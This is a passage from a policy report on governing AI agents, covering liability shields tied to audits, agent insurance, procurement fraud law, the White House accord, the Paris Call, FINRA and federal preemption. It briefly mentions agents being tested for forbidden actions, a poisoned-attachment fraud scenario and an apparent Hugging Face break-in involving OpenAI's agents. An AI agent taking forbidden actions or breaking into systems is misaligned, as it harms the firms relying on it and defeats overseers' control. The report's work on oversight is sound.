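In this example, the middle option attracts the seller and still gives it a reason to fix faults that the assessor missed. California's SB 813 ended up with the weakest option, which may attract few companies unless their customers also want the certificate.

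In American courts, a medical device manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims about the safety of devices that had gone through full premarket approval. Devices cleared through the shorter 510(k) route don't have the same protection, so patients with DePuy's faulty hip implants could sue, and the company agreed in 2013 to a settlement worth about $2.5 billion. A law on AI agents could likewise give a company little protection for a three-week document review and more for an audit that included repeated testing of the agent. The protection should end if the company hid evidence from the assessor or significantly changed the agent afterwards.

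### Insurance for agents

An insurer can require a safeguard as a condition of cover or charge less to customers who have it. Suppose the invoice firm has a 2% chance each year of losing €1 million through a poisoned attachment, an expected annual loss of €20,000. If the bank's cap and the phone checks limit the loss to €100,000, the expected annual loss falls to €2,000. An insurer that understood this could reduce the premium, which would immediately reward the firm for installing the cap.

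AIUC, a company that insures and certifies agents, explains what it wants to know in a response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It recommends measuring:

- the number and type of financial actions an agent can start
- the maximum value and speed of its transactions
- the amount and sensitivity of the data it can read
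- the time needed to detect, contain and reverse its mistakes

The company also wants each agent to have its own identity, limited access and a tested stop function. It recommends that an assessor try to make the agent take forbidden actions, and that changes to the agent's model, tools or permissions trigger a new assessment of the affected controls. AIUC argues that tests of the model alone can't show whether a particular agent is under proper control. The insurer sells the certification, so it benefits if financial firms adopt its recommendations. Still, they address the invoice firm's main risks more directly than the state laws do.

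Other insurers are reducing their exposure. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies. The invoice firm should also check its fraud cover, because a policy that pays when a thief deceives "an employee" might not pay when the thief deceives an agent.

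Insurers have reason to be cautious, because one fault could affect many customers at once. If 5,000 insured firms used the same invoice agent and each lost €100,000 in the same week, the claims would total €500 million. AIUC therefore wants financial firms and authorities to track how many institutions depend on the same model. Insurers also have few past losses to base premiums on, so a low premium may reflect competition for customers rather than a safe agent.

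### Government purchasing

A government buyer can refuse to pay for an agent that lacks the promised safeguards, or exclude a dishonest supplier from future contracts. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly makes false claims to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. In 2022, the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity, and a former employee received $2.6 million of that.

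The same law could enforce rules on agents. If a contract required tamper-resistant logs and the seller falsely certified that it had them, its engineers would have a financial reason to report the false claim. Violations would then be more likely to be detected, and detection is a weak point of the state laws. But the law would reach only companies that want government business.

### The White House accord

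On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should have:

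1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

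The first version had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates with the administration's task force in early December. SpaceX has bought xAI and now represents it.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety |
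| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one on 31 December, give it a narrow task and still keep its promise.

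Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, is more critical. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that they say only that they "will" meet regularly to set standards. He also argues that the accord does nothing to make work on safety as profitable as building more capable models.

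The December dates partly answer Martin's first objection, but not his point about profits. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, and if the company falsely claims it has, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive.

Earlier pledges had mixed results. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies pledged to have internal and external testers attack new models to find weaknesses. They intended the commitments to last until regulation replaced them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public record of keeping such commitments. The average score was about half the available points, and most companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders had no way to tell.

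### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026, covers more of the four safeguards. In the published text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to being able to shut down models under their control, including those in training or internal use. The shutdown commitment would have covered OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face break-in, but the ability to stop them would not have helped while staff saw no need to.

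The promise on outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could argue that its current practice is already enough. Signatories also commit to follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this commitment adds no obligations in countries without such standards.

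The Government.nl text lists nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. It focuses on frontier models and does not cover the permissions that ordinary firms give their agents.

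### How FINRA enforces its rules

Hassabis's proposed standards body is modelled on FINRA, which shows that an industry organisation can have real power. American law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA. FINRA writes rules, most of which need the SEC's approval, and its examiners inspect the firms. It can fine, suspend or expel a member, and the member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

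In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of its revenue the year before, and ordered it to repay customers about $12.6 million. Among other faults, Robinhood had let software approve customers for risky options trading with little human supervision. A 6% fine for an AI developer with $500 million in revenue would be $30 million, 30 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

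| Question | White House accord | Paris Call | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Companies that chose to sign | Companies and governments that chose to sign | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public, by law |
| Who checks compliance? | An auditor the company hires | No named body | FINRA's examiners |
| What happens after a violation? | Bad publicity, possibly FTC action | Bad publicity | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

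FINRA also has weaknesses. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because they had no authority over his investment advice business. An AI body with authority to examine only released models could miss problems in internal agents for the same reason. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably requires that review. Congress would therefore need to put an AI body under government supervision from the start.

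### Whether federal law should displace state rules

Congress can preempt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law on the same subject. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have preempted state regulation of AI for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The White House's legislative plan, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, would also preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator. Neither had become law by December 2026.

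The main argument for preemption is that AI services cross state borders, and one national rule is cheaper to follow than 50 different ones. This concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier developers, because California, New York and Illinois deliberately wrote similar laws. KPMG suggests that these laws could become a national standard in practice. All three laws also let developers follow federal rules for incident reports if those rules are at least as strict.

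Opponents argue that Congress acts too slowly to be the only source of protection. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. A three-year ban starting in January 2027 could delay Illinois's first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2030. But the draft would have required federal audits twice a year, so large developers might have faced stricter checks than under the Illinois law.

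In December 2025, the administration issued an executive order without waiting for Congress, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot by itself cancel a state law, and in August KPMG considered it unclear whether the government would challenge the three frontier laws.

Preemption is most justified if the federal law imposes stronger duties and penalties than state laws do. Congress could make each state rule lapse only when an equivalent federal rule takes effect, so that developers would always have a binding duty. It should also leave states free to regulate deployers' use of agents, since the federal audit proposals cover only large frontier developers. Otherwise, a law meant for a few companies could prevent a state from requiring a spending cap on the invoice agent.
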